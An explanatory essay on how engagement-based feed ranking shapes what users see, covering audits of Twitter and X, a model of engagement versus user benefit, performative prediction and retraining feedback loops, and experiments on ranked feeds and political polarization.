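Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking from the outside, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking chose for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. The newest tweets served as a baseline that already reflected whom people had chosen to follow.

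The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the author's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). The ranked tweets made readers happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, so one of the five hypotheses failed. The researchers had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, since companies test their rankings for whether users come back.

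The most useful part of the audit is participants' answers about what they wanted to see. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked timeline's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments, however, had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues then used the participants' answers to simulate a feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A ranking based on what people say they want could therefore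 shelter them from disagreement. With only three possible scores, ties were inevitable. When the researchers broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the extra bias towards the reader's own side.

The simulation chose from very few tweets, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so a real feed choosing from thousands might include civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The audit compared two whole timelines at one moment, so we can't tell from it which of the ten predictions brought the angry tweets to the top.

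### Replies and stated values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) points to replies as the behaviour that counts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They compared each person's values with those expressed in posts, which a language model labelled using a standard psychological list of 19 values, including tradition, caring and hedonism. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

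They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. People's own values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the ranking amplified (−0.15). That second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The gap between the parties therefore looks fairly reliable, but the misalignment among Republicans does not.

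To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined what participants did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values in both parties, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the ranking would learn to show them more such posts, which would attract more replies.

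This feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65 replies. The weight also comes from code published more than a year before they collected the feeds, and they say themselves that the mechanism needs a causal test. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, claims more than the data support. It states that users engage more with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the actions, mostly went to posts that matched users' values.

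Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offered some support for this after the study came out. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". He also wrote that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor's effect by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait fell roughly tenfold. If he is right, changing whose posts benefit from a reply prediction greatly reduced ragebait.

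### When longer use means less benefit

A company might misread its users even if it wanted only to benefit them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest who has emptied the bowl may hope that nobody refills it, but a host who judges what guests want by how much they eat will bring more.

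Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a considered side, and count only the considered side's benefit. The user sees items one at a time. While the considered side is still interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, and the time it takes would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the considered side stays interested with probability $q$. Separately, each item has a probability $p$, called the content's "moreishness", of triggering the impulsive side, which makes the user continue to the next item automatically.

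The considered side stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. The impulsive side then keeps the session going for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected benefit, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

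Take $\bar{v} = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, and let the company gradually make its content more moreish.

| $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the benefit shrinks. Beyond the last row the benefit would be negative, and the user would quit, because the considered side decides whether to open the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing, much as it does when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

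The problem isn't visible in the log in advance. If $p$ were 0 and $q$ were about 0.93, sessions would also average 14 items, but the user would gain 7 instead of 1. Return visits are of limited help in detecting the problem, because the user in this model comes back as long as the benefit is above zero, so a fall from 5 to 1 would leave the number of visits unchanged.

However, more compelling content may also be more valuable. If $\bar{v} = 1.5 + 0.4p$, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then declines, reaching zero when sessions average nearly 19 items. Up to $p = 0.5$, a company that pursued engagement would also be helping its users.

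The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that users know how much a typical visit is worth to them and that the content doesn't adapt during a session. It also assumes that the considered side is always right, which is debatable, since someone who means to watch lectures and ends up enjoying a comedy may not have made a mistake. We can't use the model to estimate how many real sessions resemble the bottom of the table, but it does show that longer sessions are weak evidence of benefit unless the company knows something else about the content.

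### What speaks for engagement data

Engagement data has advantages over the alternatives. Every visit produces some, with no extra effort from the user. It is also harder to fake than an opinion, because ten minutes of viewing normally takes ten minutes, whereas a survey answer takes one tap. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because stated preferences may not predict behaviour. Engagement data can still be gamed easily if the platform sets the weights carelessly. Until 2020, Facebook counted a comment containing only a full stop as 15 likes, and some people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

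Some kinds of engagement also reflect what people value fairly well. YouTube finds that viewers are on average more satisfied with videos they like or share, and the likes and reposts in the X study matched people's stated values. The critics' best evidence concerns replies, lingering and long sessions, so a company could answer much of the criticism by changing how much weight it gives each behaviour, while still ranking by behaviour.

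People also use ranked feeds more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop of academics and platform employees, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to stay with a service. A 2018 Facebook presentation, published with *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), reports that use drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off, but the employee who wrote it was ambivalent. Ranking hides posts from friends with whom a user has little in common, so adding more of these friends has no downside for the user, and people may then share fewer personal things.

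### Ranking with surveys and quality ratings

Surveying users is a more direct way to learn what they want, but it produces far less data. A site can predict the missing answers, as YouTube does, but those predictions are a proxy for survey answers, which are themselves a proxy for what people want. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and some will give the answer they think they ought to give. Someone who asks for documentaries but never watches one may be describing what they wish they watched. Satisfied users can still be misinformed, and Milli and colleagues' simulation suggests that they may prefer not to hear from their opponents.

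Companies have still found surveys useful when combined with other signals. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding quality ratings and surveys about individual items to engagement ranking can raise retention. They also find that "diverse engagement", meaning positive reactions from different kinds of users, is a good sign of quality. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Twitter in which moving politically hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

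These results suggest that the trade-off between quality and use is often smaller than executives fear. But much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and they have more reason to publicise a change that helped both users and the business than one that reduced traffic. To protect advertising revenue, a company may also reject changes that reduce traffic before it learns much about their benefits.

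Another option is to let users set the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let people set how much various values count in their feed, and tested them in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. Participants produced feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Few people would probably use such controls outside an experiment, since Cunningham and colleagues found that controls over ranking often go largely unused.

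## How repeated retraining behaves when predictions change outcomes

Each Sunday, the invented video site retrains its model on viewing that the previous model partly caused. Over many weeks, the predictions may settle, swing back and forth or grow without limit, depending largely on how strongly a prediction affects the viewing it predicts.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the deployed model, where $\theta$ now stands for the model's adjustable numbers. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, meaning the model's error on an example $z$, then the average error after deployment is

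$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

They call this the performative risk. It contains $\theta$ twice because the model determines both the predictions and the examples.

The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose that forecasting 50% of the vote for a candidate leads to a result of 53%, while forecasting 60% leads to 57%. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 50% and 60% must match the result it produces.

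### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it causes would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after deployment. In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

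The test for stability compares all models on the data that the stable model produced, while the test for optimality evaluates each model on the data that it would produce itself.

The two can differ even in a very simple case, adapted here from an example by Perdomo and colleagues. The video site predicts that a viewer will finish a video with probability $0.5 + \theta$ if it matches the viewer's history and $0.5 - \theta$ otherwise. The true probabilities are $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$, so a more extreme prediction makes viewers somewhat more likely to behave as predicted.

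| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted, matching videos | Actual, matching videos | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its error is lower because the exaggeration makes viewers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A firm's capacity to steer people is called performative power. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest prediction error, so an optimal model isn't necessarily good for viewers.

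A site can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new one to the current data and seeing whether the new one does better on that data. It can't check whether the model is optimal this way, because its log contains no data from models it never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradicts it.

### When retraining settles

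Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the data can change. If two models' parameters differ by a distance $r$, the distributions they cause differ by at most $\varepsilon r$. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance one would have to move examples to turn one distribution into the other.
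- The strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A sharply curved loss pins down the best model more firmly.
- The smoothness, $L$, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues write $\beta$ for this quantity, but $\beta$ has another meaning below.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After $k$ rounds,

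$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{stable}}\|.$$

To see why, suppose the deployed model moves by a distance $r$. The data then move by at most $\varepsilon r$, and the slope of the loss changes by at most $L\varepsilon r$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, the best-fitting model moves by at most $L\varepsilon r/\gamma$. If this bound is less than $r$, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last.

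In the example above, retraining changes $\theta$ to $0.2 + 0.2\theta$. Starting from 0, it gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. Convergence can be much slower when the condition barely holds. If $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is 0.5, ten rounds are enough to cut the gap by a factor of 1,000. If it is 0.9, the same reduction is guaranteed only after 66 rounds, which is more than a year of weekly retraining.

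A system that updates after every example, somewhat like ByteDance's continuously trained recommender, can also converge under this condition if it gradually shrinks its updates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that its expected squared distance from the stable model after $k$ updates is then roughly proportional to $1/k$.

Weak sensitivity also keeps stable and optimal models close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models are at most $2K\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $K$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal when sensitivity is higher.

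### Cutoffs and strong responses

Many real systems violate the condition because people act on a cutoff. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the probability that a road will jam. If the forecast is above 0.5, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they all take it and it jams. A forecast of 0 causes a jam, so retraining on the latest outcome gives a forecast of 1, which clears the road and makes the next forecast 0. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that a stable model may not exist. The alternating forecasts have a squared error of 1 every time, the worst possible, whereas a constant forecast of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

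Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give an example from Wisconsin public schools. Schools often offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and graduation rates jump at the cutoff. A small change in a student's prediction can therefore greatly change the outcome. Ranked pages also have cutoffs, because a video that narrowly misses the page gets few views or none. In a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice".

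Even without cutoffs, a stable model may be impractical to find when responses to predictions are strong, although one exists under mild assumptions. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that once $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which an efficient method is unlikely to exist. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. The result describes the worst case, so a particular site might have an easier problem.

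Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by training repeatedly on all past data and picking one of the resulting models at random for each prediction. In the road example, training on all past data means forecasting the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. Forecasts of exactly 0.5 cause jams and slightly higher ones prevent them, so the road jams about half the time, and no fixed forecast would have fitted those outcomes much better. Farina and Perdomo prove that, however people respond, the operator has on average no reason to retrain, provided that the training method does nearly as well over time as the best single model in hindsight.

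The practical obstacle is the number of models the operator must deploy. The companion paper reduces this to roughly $d\log(1/e)$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and $e$ is the permitted error, and shows that high accuracy can require nearly that many. It also suggests that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. Even a model with 1,000 adjustable numbers could need thousands of deployments, and people's habits would probably change before the retraining finished.

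### Hardt's stable-signal result

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle under strong feedback if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Hardt's example is viewing time. Let $s$ be a fixed signal for a video, such as its quality, and let $f_t$ be the site's prediction in round $t$. The average viewing time is assumed to be

$$\alpha s + \beta f_t,$$

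where $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $\beta$ the strength of the feedback. A high prediction leads the site to show the video more prominently, which increases viewing.

The next model chooses a prediction $a$ to minimise squared error plus a penalty, $\delta a^2$, on large predictions. Apart from random variation that the model can't affect, it minimises

$$(a - \alpha s - \beta f_t)^2 + \delta a^2.$$

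Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1+\delta)a = \alpha s + \beta f_t$, so the new prediction is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha s + \beta f_t}{1 + \delta}.$$

At a fixed point, $f_{t+1}$ and $f_t$ are equal. Solving for that value gives

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,s.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. Retraining therefore converges if $\beta$ lies between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. With $\alpha = 1$, a signal of 1 minute and a first prediction of 0, the results are:

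| $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Next four predictions, in minutes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | None |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | 2 |

Engineers usually add such a penalty to keep a model from fitting random quirks in its training data. Here it stops the feedback from growing without limit but makes the predictions inaccurate. In the last row, the site ends up predicting 2 minutes, but viewers watch for $1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 4$ minutes. All the predictions are too low by the same factor, so the order of the videos is still correct.

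Hardt also shows how to convert the penalised result into the stable point of the original, unpenalised problem. This gives a sensible answer when $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 1.5$, the stable point is $1/(1-1.5) = -2$ minutes. Retraining would leave it unchanged, but a negative viewing time is meaningless, and the minus sign would rank the worst videos first.

A more practical problem is that the penalty shrinks predictions, whereas a ranked page depends on their order. Halving every prediction would not change the page, and probably not what users view. For rankings, Hardt instead rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The proportions between predictions then converge to those of the signal for any positive $\beta$, however large. Hardt concludes that if a click is 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to item quality, repeated retraining eventually settles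 on quality.

"Eventually" could be a long time. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and two videos have signals of 0.8 and 0.6. If the site starts with predictions of 0 for the better video and 1 for the worse one, then under Hardt's formula the better one moves ahead only in the nineteenth round. With weekly retraining that takes over four months, and people may have lost interest in a news clip by then.

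### When the better video still loses

So far, $\beta$ has been the same for every video. In practice some videos probably benefit more from a prominent position, perhaps because they have a striking thumbnail. Hardt's formula still applies to each video separately, but the order can change. With $\alpha = 1$ and no penalty:

| Video | Signal | $\beta$ | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.00 |
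| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 |

Video A has the stronger signal, but B ends up ahead. These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula and don't come from Hardt's paper. Hardt notes that the result may not be proportional to the signal when feedback varies. The paper's conclusion that the ranking by the stable signal survives therefore holds only if feedback is roughly equal across items, or at least doesn't favour items with weaker signals too much.

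A penalty can restore the order. If $\delta = 1$, A's prediction becomes $1/1.5$, or 0.67, and B's becomes $0.8/1.3$, or 0.62, so A is ahead again. Any penalty above 0.5 is enough for this pair, but a site operator who doesn't know the signals can't tell how large a penalty is needed. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra penalties can eliminate meaningful equilibria.

Even when the order is right, the signal $s$ may not be a good basis for ranking. In Hardt's model, $s$ is whatever affects viewing time independently of the prediction, which could be quality but also a video's length or how hard it is to stop watching. If people spend more minutes on longer videos wherever the site puts them, retraining will learn to favour length. The result concerns whether a model's own influence overwhelms other causes of viewing, and doesn't show whether viewing time was a good objective.

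The result also depends on having data for every video. Hardt allows the model to change how often each video appears, but none may disappear. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can fail badly without such data. In lending terms, suppose every applicant would repay, and the lender's model has one adjustable number between 0 and some maximum. Raising it increases the scores of 10% of applicants and lowers those of the other 90%. With everyone's repayment records, the best setting is 0. At any positive setting, however, the lender approves only the 10% with raised scores, sees them all repay and, on retraining, raises the number to its maximum. This happens even though the model doesn't affect anyone's ability or willingness to repay.

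Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case for rejected applicants, using upper and lower limits on their probability of repaying. In a simulated lending market, the results closely matched those of retraining with complete records, but the lender needs a reliable source for the limits. For a video site, the simpler remedy is some exploration, so that the concert recording occasionally appears.

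### Measuring the strength of the feedback

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate $\beta$ under the viewing-time formula. In the first row of the earlier table, the prediction rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.75. The second change is half the first, so $\beta/(1+\delta) = 0.5$. There is no penalty in this row, so $\beta = 0.5$. The signal is then $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, and the site can calculate the final value of 2 without waiting for retraining to reach it.

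The method needs no experiment, but it assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose a school holiday adds a quarter of a minute to viewing just before the last retraining. The predictions are then 1, 1.5 and 2. The two increases are equal, so the site would estimate $\beta$ at 1 instead of 0.5 and conclude that no stable point exists. Hardt acknowledges that changing conditions undermine the estimate unless the site knows more about how they change.

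Random noise offers a sturdier method because holidays and trends have no connection with it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding a small random amount $\nu$ to each prediction before the system uses it. If videos that happened to get a positive $\nu$ have higher predictions in the next period, the system has feedback. When the feedback is linear, its strength is the slope

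$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{next prediction}, \nu)}{\text{Var}(\nu)}.$$

A slope of 0.5 means that raising today's prediction by 0.1 raises the next one by 0.05.

The noise has to be small enough not to disturb the service, so the test needs a lot of data. The standard error of the slope is the standard deviation of the next prediction divided by $\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of examples. If the standard deviation is 1 for the predictions and 0.1 for the noise, 10,000 examples give a standard error of 0.1. Wager and colleagues reduce this error by first subtracting the part of the next prediction that today's prediction explains. If that part accounts for 90% of the variance, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

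They also extended the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a cutoff, and tested it on a classifier from a live search engine. They fitted the classifier to half of roughly 100,000 logged examples, then simulated feedback on the other half over five periods, using about six invented rules. The estimate recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the researchers chose rules that broke one of the method's assumptions. They did, however, specify where the method should look for a jump. The pilot suggests that the method could work at realistic scale, but it didn't measure any feedback that the search engine caused.

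On the video site, the same kind of noise could show whether $\beta$ differs between types of video. The site would randomly raise some predictions and lower others, then compare the effect on viewing time for each type, such as concert recordings or news clips. But if the noise is too small to move a video onto or off the page, the test could find almost no feedback even where a slightly larger change would have a big effect. The test could also miss effects that spread between videos. For example, retraining on extra views of one sourdough lesson may raise the predictions for every other baking video, regardless of the noise the site added to them.

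## How viewers and creators change in response

The retraining formulas sum up people's response to a prediction in one number, $\beta$. But two sites with the same $\beta$ could affect people quite differently. On one, viewers might forget a new kind of video as soon as the site stopped showing it, while on the other they might go looking for it elsewhere. Creators respond too, and what they upload limits what any ranking can show.

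### Four kinds of response

Suppose a viewer of the invented video site watched no political arguments in January but watches an hour of them a week by March. At least four changes could explain this.

- **A passing reaction** is a response to what is on the screen, and it ends soon afterwards. An insulting title annoys the viewer, who clicks.
- **A learned habit** is an action that a familiar cue triggers because the person has repeated it many times. The viewer opens the site at lunch and plays whatever is at the top, without particularly wanting it.
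- **A preference shift** is a change in what a person wants that is caused by what a system showed them. The viewer now likes political arguments.
- **Deliberate adaptation** is behaviour based on a belief about how the system works. The viewer wants more news, believes the site counts finished videos, and so lets the arguments play to the end.

These can overlap, since a reaction repeated daily may become a habit, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the site changed.

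| Response | If the site removed the videos for a month | On a different site |
|---|---|---|
| Passing reaction | Viewing stops, and the viewer doesn't miss it | No lasting interest |
| Habit | The viewer still opens the site at lunch and plays something else | Little carries over, because the cues differ |
| Preference shift | The viewer searches for political arguments | The viewer looks for them there too |
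| Deliberate adaptation | The viewer tries another way to get news | Depends on how the viewer thinks that site works |

A log of clicks and minutes contains the same hour in all four cases. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the problem with two equations. A person has an internal state $x_t$, which nobody observes, and produces behaviour $y_t$, which the system records. In their example, $x_t$ is attention span, $u_t$ is the quality of the recommended video and $y_t$ is watch time:

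$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, \qquad y_t = u_t x_t.$$

A watch time of 1 could come from a good video and a tired viewer ($u = 1$, $x = 1$) or from a mediocre video and a fresh one ($u = 0.5$, $x = 2$). A short test can also mislead. If quality has been 1 for a long time, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the site then halves the quality, watch time drops immediately to 1. Attention then begins to shrink too, so watch time falls to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56 over the next three rounds, approaching 0.5. A test that stopped after one round would measure a fall of half, but the eventual fall is three quarters.

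To separate the four responses, researchers need something besides the log, such as a survey, a record of what people do elsewhere, or an experiment that changes the page. Most such experiments so far have been about politics.

### Switching a ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a feed with the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) followed over 20,000 participants on each platform for three months. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, polarization on issues and affective polarization (hostility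 towards supporters of the other party) didn't change significantly.

During the experiment, after the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the control group was using. The ordinary ranking may therefore look better on misinformation than it usually was. This matters less for the results on attitudes, but they too come from comparing the chronological feed with an unusually restrictive version of the ordinary one.

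A later experiment on X tested switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

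Among participants who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect on participants who started with it on. That group was three times as large, so the difference can't be explained by too few participants. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

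Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the follow button. X's ranking showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began following the activists. Of the people who switched the ranking on, 11.7% followed a conservative account by the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. A followed account keeps appearing for months, even if the user wouldn't choose it again, and it appears in the chronological feed too. Switching the ranking off therefore doesn't fully undo its effect. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had been using the ranked feed.

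This explanation fits the data well, but it isn't the only one. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the sample to match the groups on these traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

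### Removing hostile posts

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes thousands of things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied exposure to one kind of post. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. A browser extension then moved flagged posts far down the X feeds of some participants and added extra ones to the feeds of others. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people, and made no changes to their feeds in the first three days.

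Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group when flagged posts were reduced by 91%, and 2.5 degrees colder when flagged posts were increased by 23%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the warming runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

The emotional effects look more like passing reactions. In short surveys inside the feed, reducing hostile posts lowered anger by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and adding them raised it by about the same amount. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, but it measured how often people had felt angry over the past week, so it could have missed a small change in how angry they felt.

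In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but much longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, they used five alternative rankings to change participants' desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and another added posts from credible news sources. Among 9,386 participants, the alternatives together narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. Their index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

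Stray and colleagues say that this 1.5-degree change is close to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but the 2.1 covers only feelings towards the other party, while the 1.5 also includes some cooling towards one's own. The evidence for a fall in polarization is also fairly weak. The fall was statistically significant at the 5% level, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and only two of the five rankings had a significant effect alone. Still, all five estimates were in the same direction, and six months is long enough for the novelty to wear off. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and they spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

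### Short sessions with slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the popular account that YouTube's recommendations gradually move viewers towards extremes. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a copy of YouTube they had built. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes the design. Each participant began with a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from four of YouTube's own recommendations. Some participants saw recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others saw an evenly balanced set.

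Slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. That counts against the idea that one evening of one-sided suggestions turns ordinary viewers into extremists. But the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The researchers say the design can't rule out effects from long exposure or in unusually susceptible people.

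### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they appear to in headlines. Neither Meta's experiment on Facebook and Instagram nor the X experiment detected a change in affective polarization when people switched between ranked and chronological feeds. The effects found in the X experiment were on questions about current events, and they appeared only when people switched the ranking on, which Meta's experiment didn't test. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current events are more malleable than party identity.

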